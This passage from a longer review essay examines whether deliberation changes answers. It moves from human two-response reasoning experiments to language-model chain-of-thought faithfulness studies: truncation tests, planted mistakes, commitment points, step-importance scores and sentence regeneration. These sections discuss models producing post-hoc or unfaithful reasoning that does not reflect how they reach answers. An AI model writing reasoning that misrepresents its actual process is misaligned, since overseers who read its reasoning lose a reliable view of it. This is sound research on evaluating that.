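The older view does not easily explain why anyone would start to deliberate. If only deliberation can produce the answer 5 cents, a person who has thought of 10 cents has nothing to compare it with, and would have to deliberate to discover that they needed to deliberate. De Neys considers several ways to avoid this circularity, such as a low-effort form of deliberation that always runs in the background. He argues that they fail for a similar reason: if low-effort deliberation is enough to find the right answer, the more effortful kind is unnecessary, and if it isn't, it cannot detect the conflict.

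His own proposal is that intuition can supply both answers. Through schooling and practice, ideas that once took effort become automatic, so a problem may call up a logical intuition along with the misleading one. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1. When two intuitions compete, the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are their strengths. The person starts to deliberate when U rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below it again.

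Suppose the threshold is 0.7 (all the numbers here are invented). If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.8 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.2, then U is 0.4 and the person answers 10 cents without deliberating. If "5 cents" instead has a strength of 0.7, U is 0.9 and the person starts to deliberate. Deliberation then changes the strengths. If the person works out that 10 cents would make the total $1.20, the strength of that answer might drop to 0.1, which lowers U to 0.4 and ends the deliberation. If a problem prompts no intuition, U is 1, so the person has to deliberate to get any answer.

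According to De Neys, deliberation can do several things, sometimes at once. It can suppress one of the intuitions, or work out a new answer by following rules, such as computing 22 × 3 and adding two zeros to multiply 220 by 30. It can also look for an argument that supports an intuition. If the person finds no reason to believe the answer is 10 cents, that intuition weakens, which may bring it closer in strength to the competing intuition and prolong the deliberation.

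This account implies that a person stops deliberating when they feel sure enough, whether or not they have verified anything. In the example, a persuasive but bad argument for 10 cents could raise that intuition to 1.0 and bring U down to the threshold. If the argument had a slightly stronger effect on either intuition, it would end the deliberation just as a successful check would. The account therefore explains how someone can deliberate at length and remain wrong.

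De Neys presents this as a working model, and the evidence for it is mixed. Participants gave longer second answers in trials where they had been less confident, which fits the model well. But in the word puzzles, participants who were less confident in a wrong first answer were no more likely to correct it. This does not refute the model, since uncertainty is supposed to trigger deliberation but not guarantee its success. However, it means low confidence does not reliably predict a correction.

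### Judging news headlines

Deliberation changed people's answers in a consistent direction when they judged whether news was true. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested two explanations for belief in political misinformation. The first is that people believe false stories because they don't stop to think. The second is that people who do think use the time to defend their political identity, so deliberation should make them more willing to believe headlines that favor their own side and less willing to believe the rest.

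In a preliminary test, 623 of the study's 1,635 participants judged politically neutral headlines. The other 1,012 took part in the main experiment, where each person saw 16 headlines from social media, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers favoring Republicans and Democrats. Some participants judged each headline once, with no constraints. The others first judged it within seven seconds while remembering the positions of five dots in a grid of 16 squares, and then judged it again with no constraints.

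After deliberating, participants believed fewer of the false headlines, while their belief in the true ones hardly changed. The improvement was about the same whether or not a headline favored their own party. Participants believed more of the headlines that favored their party, but this bias was as strong in their first judgments as in those they made after deliberating.

This is better evidence of verification than an unchanged answer could be. If participants had only become more skeptical, they would have believed fewer true headlines as well. If they had only looked for reasons to support their first judgment, they would have had no reason to stop believing false headlines more often than true ones. Something they did in the second stage, such as recalling a relevant fact or noticing that a claim was implausible, distinguished true headlines from false ones. The experiment does not show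 what that was, or whether participants also did it for the headlines on which they didn't change their minds.

### Training the first answer

A person who has learned how to solve a problem may no longer need to deliberate about it. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, tested this with 147 French speakers. They used base-rate problems, versions of the bat-and-ball problem, and problems in which people tend to judge a combination of two traits more probable than one of the traits alone. Participants solved problems in the two-response format before and after a short intervention of three practice problems. After each practice problem, 70 participants received an explanation and the other 77 did not.

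One practice problem gave the price of a banana and an apple as $1.40 together, with the banana costing $1 more. The explanation gave the right answer, 20 cents, and then tested the tempting one: if the apple cost 40 cents, the banana would cost $1.40 and the total would be $1.80. So participants read a worked example of verification. Afterwards, most of them gave the right answer to new problems immediately:

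| Right answers | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, before | Untrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 37.8% | 82.8% | 32.8% | 39.2% |
| Second answer | 51.5% | 84.2% | 42.8% | 44.2% |

Before training, the trained group's second answers were 13.7 percentage points more accurate than their first answers. After training, the difference was 1.4 points. The share of trials with a wrong first answer and a right second answer fell by 13.5 points, while the share with two right answers rose by 41.9 points. Deliberation contributed less after training because there were fewer wrong first answers to correct, as in the toy model of a check. Someone who saw only the later trials might conclude that deliberation does almost nothing for these problems, even though the same people had benefited from it less than an hour earlier.

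Franiatte and colleagues conclude that training improved people's intuitions rather than making them better at correcting their mistakes. It is less clear how much the participants understood. In every problem of the bat-and-ball type, the right answer is half of the tempting one, so a person could succeed by halving the number that comes to mind. Trained participants still did well on control problems where the obvious answer was right, so they were not simply rejecting whatever seemed obvious. When the researchers asked for a reason after the last problem of each task, trained participants gave a correct one for 105 of their 170 right answers. The researchers tested them straight after training, on problems with the same structure, so the results do not show how long the effect lasts or whether it carries over to other kinds of problem.

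### Do deadlines and memory tasks prevent deliberation?

All of these results depend on the first answer involving little deliberation. Participants therefore have to answer before the deadline, and the deadline has to be short enough to limit deliberation.

In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) compared 18 conditions in an online experiment with 3,667 people. Participants answered five problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. They met a 10-second limit 62.6% of the time and a five-second limit 30% of the time. Two versions of the two-response format also set a five-second limit for the first answer. Participants met that limit 23.6% and 27.8% of the time, and the typical first answer took eight or nine seconds.

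Most of those first answers were therefore slower than the experimenters had intended. The limit still lowered scores in the standard two-response version, where participants got about 1.6 of the five problems right at first, compared with 2.2 for people who had no limit. But the hurry also led to more non-intuitive mistakes, such as answering 1 cent or 9 cents where intuition suggests 10. Lower scores under time pressure are thus partly due to people misreading the problem or clicking at random, not only to their relying on intuition.

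Participants complied better with the memory task, identifying the right pattern 84.2% of the time with four dots and 87.3% with five dots in a larger grid. Yet the task lowered scores less than the five-second limit did. Participants who remembered the dots had paid attention to them, but they may still have had capacity left for the problem.

Bago and De Neys discarded late answers. Participants missed the three-second deadline on 12% of trials when it was used alone and on 6.3% when it was combined with the memory task. Compliance was much better than Isler and Yilmaz found, probably because the problems were shorter and appeared one line at a time. But the deadline was based on average reading time, which varied a great deal between participants, so a fast reader could have had a second or more to spare. For syllogisms, participants also saw both premises before the three seconds began.

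Discarding trials causes a different problem, because the remaining trials may not be typical. In the combined experiment, Bago and De Neys removed 16.7% of trials for late answers or wrong dot patterns. Beucler and De Neys removed 20.1% in their first experiment and 36.7% in their second. If people lose more trials on hard puzzles, the remaining puzzles will be easier and a larger share of first answers will be right. Beucler and De Neys tested this by counting missed deadlines as wrong answers, and found that right first answers became slightly less common but remained frequent.

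People who remember the dots may also be better reasoners. In their news experiment, Bago and colleagues found a small correlation (r = 0.11) between success on the memory task and scores on Frederick's test of reflective thinking, so they kept the trials on which people had forgotten the pattern. This correlation may help explain an odd result in the 2017 experiments, where participants were right both times on 35.1% of syllogisms with instructions alone but on 49.7% with the deadline and memory task together. Bago and De Neys take the lack of any decline as evidence that right first answers don't come from deliberation. That seems reasonable, but the memory task is unlikely to have made anyone more logical, so at least some of the increase probably came from differences between the groups or the loss of weaker reasoners' trials.

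No experiment can rule out deliberation completely. Dual-process theory does not specify how much time or mental effort separates deliberation from intuition, so a critic can always say that the deadline should have been shorter. De Neys acknowledges this but replies that tighter limits usually leave the results unchanged. For instance, Beucler and De Neys found similar non-correction rates with six-second and eight-second limits. Their first limit, though, was about the time by which a quarter of right answers had arrived when people had no limit. These experiments establish that many right answers need little time and effort, whether or not we call the thinking behind them deliberation.

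### Does the first answer affect the second?

Giving a first answer might make people reluctant to change it, either because they want to be consistent or because the answer influences how they see the problem. Having a second attempt could also help them. Experimenters can test for both effects by comparing second answers with those of people who answer only once, without constraints.

In the word puzzles, people who answered once were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.2% and 66.7% for second answers in the two experiments. The differences were not statistically significant, but only about 50 people answered once, so the experiments could have missed a small effect in either direction. Isler and Yilmaz also found no significant difference between second answers and answers given without a time limit, even though they showed participants their first answers while asking for the second.

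The news experiment gave a different result. When headlines were neutral or went against a participant's politics, people who had made a hurried first judgment were worse at telling true from false in their second judgment than people who judged only once. Bago and colleagues call this anchoring. They found no such effect for headlines that suited a participant's politics, and they have no explanation for the difference. Where anchoring occurs, some people keep a wrong first answer that they would have avoided if asked only once. The two-response format therefore raises the non-correction rate and makes deliberation look less effective than it is.

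## Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer

In a two-response experiment, a person gives one early answer and one late one. An experimenter can get many early answers from a language model by cutting a single chain of thought at different places and making the model answer from what is left. Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, introduced this truncation test in 2023, and researchers have since adapted it to reasoning models.

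### The original truncation test

Lanham and colleagues used a model with 175 billion parameters, trained to be a helpful assistant, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged only four sentences. The test had four steps:

1. Split the chain of thought into sentences.
2. Keep none of the sentences, then the first, then the first two, and so on up to the full text.
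3. Each time, ask the model for the single most likely answer.
4. Count how often that answer matches the one the model gives after the full text.

Plotting the share of matching answers against the share of text kept gives a curve that ends at 100%. The researchers summarized each curve by the area above it. Suppose the answers match 50%, 60%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the time as a chain of thought's four sentences are added one by one. If we join these points with straight lines, the area above the curve is 0.26. An area of 0 would mean the answer never changed, and a larger area means the answer depends on more of the text.

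| Questions | Area over the curve | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
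| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed more than 60% of answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on each of the three science sets. To the researchers' surprise, the area was only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-largest area, yet its accuracy rose by only one percentage point, so the reasoning must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected. On HellaSwag, it made more right answers wrong than it corrected.

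The area follows accuracy without reasoning much more closely. It was larger on tasks where that accuracy was lower, with TruthfulQA only slightly out of order. This is partly arithmetic. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time with reasoning and 96% without. Two answers to a question can differ only if at least one is wrong, so they could differ on at most about 8% of these questions, whatever the reasoning did.

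Lanham and colleagues infer that once the model stops updating its answer, the remaining reasoning is post-hoc because the conclusion was already inevitable. The test doesn't show that the conclusion was inevitable, since an answer that stayed the same in this chain of thought might have changed if a later check had failed. They are more careful about what post-hoc reasoning implies, writing that reasoning that is not post-hoc may still be unfaithful, "nor does being post-hoc exclude faithfulness". nostalgebraist later made the same point about easy questions.

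### Mistakes, filler and paraphrases

Three further tests in the same study helped narrow down what the model was using. In one, a second model rewrote a sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four, so 7.2% of the population had at least four. The altered reasoning used 20% instead of 24%, and the model arrived at 6%. That was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

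Lanham and colleagues give this as an example of the model picking the nearest option, but 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%. If the model had picked 6%, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the mistake to the end. Multiple-choice questions can therefore hide some of a model's dependence on its reasoning. A model that notices the mistake and corrects it will also give an unchanged answer. Even so, planted mistakes gave a larger area than truncation on every set of questions. The areas for planted mistakes ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA, and the sets ranked in almost the same order as they did for truncation.

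The other two tests examined whether the benefit came from something other than what the text said. Replacing the chain of thought with dots, up to the length of the longest chain sampled, did not raise accuracy, so extra positions at which to compute were not enough to help this model. The researchers also had a language model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, then let the original model finish. They left the ending unchanged because it nearly always states the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its exact choice of words.

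### Model size and accuracy

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes only by removing all the reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer without the reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, answers changed less often as models grew larger and as the sums became easier. The researchers concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied.

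The toy model of a check gives the same pattern without any change in how the language model reasons. A more capable language model gets more first answers right, so the same check changes fewer answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic, 2024) repeated the size experiment with three other families of models and found similar trends under certain conditions. It also identified a problem with scoring small models this way, because they may favor certain answer options regardless of the question. Suppose a model chooses A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% each, at random. Its answers with and without reasoning will match 52% of the time (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), compared with 25% for a model that chooses evenly. The higher match rate would make its reasoning look unused, but it comes only from the model's preference for A.

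Once Bentham and colleagues corrected for this bias, the smaller models looked much more faithful. But accuracy accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the corrected measure (R² = 0.74), so they doubt that it is a valid measure of faithfulness. More capable models might still write less faithful reasoning, but comparing answers with and without reasoning can't separate that from their already being right more often.

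### One chain of thought cut at five points

Reasoning models write far longer chains of thought, so researchers can try to find a commitment point, after which the forced answer no longer changes. The result depends heavily on the method. Suppose a model has to work out how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5, and an experimenter forces an answer before the reasoning starts and after each of its four sentences.

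| Last sentence kept | Forced answer | Probability of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0.10 |
| "50 numbers are divisible by 2 and 20 by 5." | 70 | 0.05 |
| "But 10 are divisible by both, so the count is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60." | 60 | 0.90 |
| "Check: those divisible by neither end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which makes 40." | 40 | 0.45 |
| "100 − 40 = 60, so 60 stands." | 60 | 0.97 |

The commitment point comes just before the check if it is defined as where the forced answer first matches the final one, or where the probability of 60 rises most. But if it is defined as where the forced answer last changes, it comes at the end of the check, because the model briefly answered 40. That 40 may not indicate which answer the model had reached, because the experimenter interrupted the model in the middle of a subtraction and it gave the most recent number in the text.

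Cutting the reasoning off just before the check shows that the remaining text is enough for the model to answer 60. It doesn't show whether the removed text was a check or a justification, because either would normally leave a correct answer unchanged.

A match does not even show that the model had settled on the answer before the cut, because it may work out the answer only when forced to give one. If the experimenter had cut the second sentence after "divisible by both", the model might still have answered 60 by doing the calculation without writing it down.

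### When reasoning models settle on an answer

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured when a model's answer last changed during its reasoning. They tested four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, forcing an answer after each sentence by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer. Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

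These averages combine four very different tasks. The figures for Qwen3-4B were:

| Task | Answer changed at least once | Average tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 555 |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 80.6% | 847 |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 148 |
| Choosing a software tool | 2.3% | 647 |

The model almost always chose the same tool with or without reasoning, which lowers the overall rate of change. On the mathematics problems, it changed its answer four times out of five, so "decide early" describes its behavior there poorly. The token counts must leave out chains of thought with no switch, since all of their text would count as coming after the decision. The 647 tokens for choosing a tool therefore come from only about 23 of 1,000 chains of thought.

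The researchers also smoothed the sequence of answers, accepting a new answer only after it had lasted for several sentences. On the mathematics problems, this reduced the average number of switches from 7.2 to 1.6. They regard the brief switches as noise, and some probably are, like the 40 in the invented example. But a model that seriously considered an alternative and rejected it would also show a brief switch. Smoothing removes both kinds, so a model that reconsidered its answer several times can look as though it never changed its answer.

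On harder problems, including those from Humanity's Last Exam and AIME 2026, the models wrote 32% to 67% of their reasoning tokens after they last switched answers. A check that corrects an answer counts as a switch, so the text after the last switch contains no corrections by definition. Their absence therefore does not show that the models' later checks were poor.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the largest jump in confidence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate-level science questions. After each sentence, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, asked for an answer and recorded the model's confidence from the probability of the answer's first token. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the jump is

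Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. In 3,119 chains of thought by gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence tended to rise suddenly rather than build up. The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

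When forced to answer before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often gave, with high confidence, an answer that it replaced later in its reasoning. On MATH-500, the chains of thought in which this happened were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Forced answers alone don't show whether the model changed its answer by checking it or by continuing an unfinished calculation.

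The third method is to find the earliest point in the reasoning at which a forced answer matches the model's final answer. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, applied it to five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics and science problems. Depending on the model, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point.

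Min and colleagues describe these as tokens written after the model "has already committed to its final answer", but a first match is weak evidence of commitment. The model may have given that answer, abandoned it and returned to it later. It may also have matched by luck, which is easy with four options, and each further cut gives it another chance to do so. The figure therefore probably overstates how much text comes after the model has settled on its answer.

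### Is the remaining text epiphenomenal?

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the commitment boundary epiphenomenal. In philosophy, an epiphenomenon is a by-product with no effects of its own, so calling the text epiphenomenal is a stronger claim than calling it unnecessary. A related study, *Reasoning Theater*, calls reasoning "performative" when it continues after the model's activations already encode the answer.

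Part of their evidence is that confidence stayed high after the boundary, meaning above the midpoint between the model's confidence without reasoning and its confidence with all of it. If those values were 0.2 and 1.0, the midpoint would be 0.6, so a later rise from 0.65 to 1.0 would not count as a change. Such rises may be uncommon, since most of the confidence values for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 were near one extreme or the other, but a check that made the model moderately more confident could still go unnoticed.

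How they selected the chains of thought matters more. To study reasoning that made a difference, they kept only chains where the model was wrong without reasoning and where the full reasoning raised its probability of the right answer by at least 0.5. Nearly all of these chains therefore ended in the right answer, so the later checks had almost nothing to correct.

The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems, adding or subtracting up to 5. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. When they altered half, the figures were 27% and 72%.

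This is good evidence that the earlier text matters, but the two conditions differed in more than the position of the altered numbers. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that could correct the errors. When they altered the later numbers, they left the earlier reasoning intact. The model still changed its answer 28% of the time when half of the later numbers were wrong, so the later text also has some effect on the answer.

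Some of those changes may come from copying, because the later text often repeats the answer and the alterations would sometimes change that answer. But the model was clearly using something in that text. Normally the two parts agree, so removing the later one makes no difference, as we would expect if the answer is overdetermined, meaning that either part alone can support it.

In discussing limitations, Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as "fully functionally useless". They measured its effect only on forced answers, and it might adjust the model's confidence or help in a later exchange. This more cautious position fits the evidence better than the word "epiphenomenal" does. The researchers also found that sentences starting with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common before the boundary as after it, so these words do not reliably show whether the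 model is still changing its answer.

### Stable answers that later change

A researcher can locate a commitment point only with the rest of the chain of thought to compare. Someone who wants to save tokens has to decide when to stop without seeing what comes next. Min and colleagues tested two simple rules for this by applying them to completed chains of thought:

- **Confidence:** stop when the model's confidence in its forced answer exceeds 0.95. The answer was wrong at 44% of these stops. In 42% of those cases, the model reached the right answer when it continued.
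- **Agreement:** stop when three forced answers in a row are the same. The answer was wrong at 64% of these stops, and in 55% of those cases the model later reached the right answer.

Multiplying the last two figures suggests that stopping once three answers agree would replace an eventual right answer with a wrong one about a third of the time. Three identical answers are therefore poor evidence that a model has finished using its reasoning. A model that has not yet produced an answer may give the same guess each time someone interrupts it, then work out the right answer for the first time. A later change to the right answer therefore does not necessarily show that the model checked its earlier one.

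Min and colleagues got much better results with a more careful rule. Their system, PUMA, uses a small model trained to detect when a step repeats earlier reasoning. It usually stops only if the forced answers at such points are confident and agree, though a separate rule covers reasoning that goes in circles. Across the five models, PUMA removed 26.2% of tokens on average with no loss of average accuracy. This is good evidence that a substantial part of the text adds little to accuracy, although that part is only about half as large as the first-match figures imply.

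Accuracy fell on some benchmarks even when the average rose. For the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.2%. The whole gain came from two AIME exams, which have only 30 questions each but count as much in the average as the larger benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.6% on MATH-500 and from 57.6% to 55.6% on OlympiadBench. Drops this small could be chance, but we would also expect small drops from removing checks that rarely find an error.

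### How the cut affects the answer

A reasoning model normally stops reasoning on its own, usually after reaching a conclusion. In a truncation test, the experimenter cuts the reasoning off, sometimes in the middle of an argument, and often supplies the start of the answer. Scalena and colleagues used "Therefore, the final answer is", which they acknowledge pushes the model to commit to an answer it might otherwise have kept reconsidering.

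Forcing an early answer can bias the results in either direction. If the model has to answer halfway through a calculation, it may give an intermediate result, which makes the text that was cut look more important than it was. If the model can finish the calculation without writing it down, the missing text looks less important, even if the model would normally have relied on it.

Reading the forced answers can also introduce errors. When Scalena and colleagues' software could not find an answer in what the model wrote, they counted the model as having no answer yet, but it may have written one in an unexpected form. Relying on the first token can also mislead, because different answers can share it. Qwen3-14B writes 49 as separate digits, so a high probability for "4" could mean confidence in either 49 or 420.

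Scalena and colleagues discarded chains of thought where this happened, about 9% overall but 57% for gemma on AIME 2025. Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable token on their numeric problems, because they expected most answers to be a single token. If a Qwen3 model changed its answer from 420 to 49, their method could miss the change because both answers start with 4.

Limiting the number of tokens is a cruder way to cut reasoning short, since the limit can fall in the middle of a sentence or a number. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens each of four models used without a limit, then allowed them 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. On AIME problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53% right when told to answer without reasoning, but 17% when it reasoned with half its usual tokens. Gemini 3 Flash got 67% right without reasoning, but 17% with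 a tenth of its usual tokens. Grok 4.1 still got 83% right with a tenth of its usual tokens.

Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the models, for example by introducing quantities they never work out. If so, the models were using the text, and it made their answers worse. But a model that reaches the limit may not have written an answer, which the scoring would count as wrong. Su and colleagues do not describe how they obtained an answer in such cases.

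Missing answers explain one of their results more easily than misleading text does. When Gemini had to reason in ordinary language, without code, it got none of the problems right with 30% or 50% of its usual tokens. It could solve about two-thirds of them without any reasoning, so misleading text would have had to ruin every answer. Experimenters could tell the two explanations apart by ending the reasoning at the limit, asking for an answer as Lanham and colleagues did, and counting missing answers separately from wrong ones.

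## Changing or regenerating individual reasoning steps

A truncation test cannot single out one step, because cutting the reasoning at that step removes everything after it as well. To study a single step, an experimenter changes it and then has to decide what to do with the text that follows. That decision can determine the result. Take the invented chain of thought that counts the whole numbers from 1 to 100 divisible by 2 or 5, and suppose an experimenter changes "50 + 20 − 10 = 60" to "50 + 20 − 10 = 63". The experimenter can then:

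- keep the later sentences, which still end in "so 60 stands", so the model will probably answer 60 whether or not it took in the altered line
- remove the later sentences and force an answer, in which case the model may repeat the 63
- remove the later sentences and let the model go on writing, in which case it may check the count, get 60 and correct the mistake

The answer stays at 60 with the first method because the altered line hardly matters, and with the third because the model detected the error. Lanham and colleagues used the third method when they planted mistakes. Zhao and colleagues used the second and added a way to identify steps that matter only as alternatives to other steps.

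### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. To test a step, they keep the text up to and including it, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer that the model reached after its full chain of thought. They repeat this for all four combinations of the step intact or altered and the text before it intact or altered. They alter a step by raising or lowering its numbers by 1, 2 or 3, or by deleting the step if it has no numbers. In the earlier text, they alter only the numbers.

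These invented probabilities show how the score works:

| | Step intact | Step altered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The top row is the necessity test, which measures whether the model needs the step when it has everything before it. The bottom row is the sufficiency test, which measures whether the step can bring about the answer when its other support is weak. The True-Thinking Score is the mean of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

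- Necessity effect = 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01
- Sufficiency effect = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70
- True-Thinking Score = ½(|0.01| + |0.70|) = 0.355

The necessity effect is large for steps that the model needs jointly, such as the radii and Euler's formula in the triangle problem. For an alternative route, such as the second calculation using coordinates, only the sufficiency effect is large, so testing necessity alone would make the step look unused. Zhao and colleagues ignore the signs of these effects because a model that follows a wrong step to a wrong answer is still using the step.

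The experiments covered three open reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On AIME problems, the Qwen model's steps scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. High-scoring and low-scoring steps were mixed throughout the chains of thought, although later steps tended to score higher. The pattern was similar on easier mathematics and on commonsense questions. The commonsense steps had few numbers to alter, so another language model rewrote them.

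The 2.3% figure understates how many steps the model uses, because a score above 0.7 requires both effects to exceed 0.4. Each effect can be at most 1, so a step that matters only as an alternative can score no more than 0.5. The threshold therefore excludes the steps that the sufficiency test was meant to identify, including the one in the table. But the broader finding does not depend on that threshold. Steps scoring above 0.3 account for at least 0.028 of the average score of about 0.03, so the other 93.6% contribute almost nothing.

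About 12% of the Qwen model's self-verification steps scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those by Nemotron, the smallest model. In one example, a model has to find the side length of an octagon made by cutting the corners off a 10-inch square. It gets 10√2 − 10, or 4.14 inches, then writes "Wait", recomputes the value to seven decimal places and rounds it to 4.14 again. The steps in this check had almost no effect on the model's confidence in its answer.

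Zhao and colleagues then tried to steer the model into using correct checks that it had ignored after they altered the earlier numbers. They added a vector equal to the difference between the model's average activations on steps scoring at least 0.9 and on steps scoring 0. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases, so the ignored checks often contained information that the model could use.

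A separate test suggests that the vector does more than disturb the model. The test used AMC problems in which the Qwen model had previously ignored an altered step. The vector made the model abandon the right answer in 55% of these cases, compared with 4% for a random vector of the same size.

The researchers describe the score as an approximate probe of a model's reasoning that may miss some causal pathways. They warn that the results may not carry over to larger, leading models, which they could not afford to test.

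### Reading a check and writing one

A check can score well only if it points to the answer. Suppose the invented chain of thought ends its check with "That matches the first count" instead of "so 60 stands". The experimenter deletes this sentence because it contains no number. If the earlier steps are intact, the model answers 60 with or without the sentence. If they are altered, the sentence doesn't make 60 more likely, because it doesn't mention 60. Both effects are close to zero, however carefully the model compared the two counts. "So 60 stands" could score much higher just because it gives the model a 60 to copy.

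Testing a check as fixed text has a deeper problem. In the sufficiency test, the experimenter alters the earlier numbers after the model has written the check, so the sentence still reads "That matches the first count" regardless of the new numbers. If the first count had been 63 when the model reached that point, it might have written "that doesn't match" and started again.

Writing a sentence can affect a model's later reasoning even if the model doesn't use that sentence when it answers. As a model writes a check, each result influences what it writes next, including whether it keeps the answer or reconsiders it. Once the check has passed, the model may no longer need the text. The True-Thinking Score measures how much the model relies on finished text. To test whether writing a check affects what follows, an experimenter has to insert an error before the check and let the model continue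 from there.

This does not fully explain the octagon result. The check states the right answer, so a model that read it should have become more confident in 4.14 when the earlier numbers were wrong. A model that ignores a correct result there might also ignore one it had just written. The test is still unusual, because the fixed check never points out that its result disagrees with the earlier one. A model that found an error while writing would probably say so, which might make the correction harder to ignore.

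### Regenerating a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write again after each change. For each sentence in a chain of thought, they:

1. keep the text up to and including the sentence and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times
2. cut the text just before the sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times, starting with a new sentence
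3. discard the continuations from step 2 where the new sentence means much the same as the original
4. compare the final answers in the two sets

They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is the share of responses that give answer x without the original sentence and Q(x) is the share with it. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. If a model gives one of two answers 50% of the time without the sentence and 80% with it, the divergence is 0.22.

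Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong chain of thought for each. Their sample therefore included plenty of errors for the model to correct, unlike samples in studies that keep only chains ending in the right answer.

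They also forced an answer after each sentence. By this measure, sentences that carried out calculations seemed to matter most, whereas regeneration gave the most importance to sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt. Many calculations follow almost automatically from a plan, so the choice of plan has more influence on the model's final answer.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits there are in the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Its thirteenth sentence was a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually gave the right answer, 19. Accuracy rose sharply at that sentence when the rest of the reasoning was regenerated, but not when the model was forced to answer immediately, because it had not yet carried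 out the plan.

The True-Thinking Score has the same limitation, since it also forces an answer right after the step. Early in a hard problem, the probability of the final answer may be close to zero whether or not the step is intact. A step can then score near zero even if all the later work depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher and why so few steps on AIME problems scored highly.

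When Bogdan and colleagues regenerated reasoning sentences, self-checking sentences had relatively low importance, but this is weak evidence that checks do little. They used a language model to sort sentences by function, which can put checks that pass and checks that find an error in different categories. Their example of self-checking ends in "Correct", while "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" is their example of managing uncertainty, one of the two most important categories. They also left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, and many confirming checks occur there.

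Regeneration can also show what causes a model to check its work. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s are needed to number the pages of a 488-page book. It counted 187 fours and 98 eights, subtracted to get 89, and wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." Writing that sentence made the model 32 percentage points more likely to say it would go through each step again. The model was therefore checking in response to what it had just written, which a test on fixed text could not have shown.

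The doubt led the model to check its work, but the checking did not fix its mistake, and the final answer was still wrong. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49, so the difference should have been 90.

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally study error correction, and that several parts of a chain of thought may independently lead to the same later sentence. The method is also unreliable when fewer than about ten of the 100 new sentences differ in meaning from the original, because that leaves too few to compare.

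### Steps that come back

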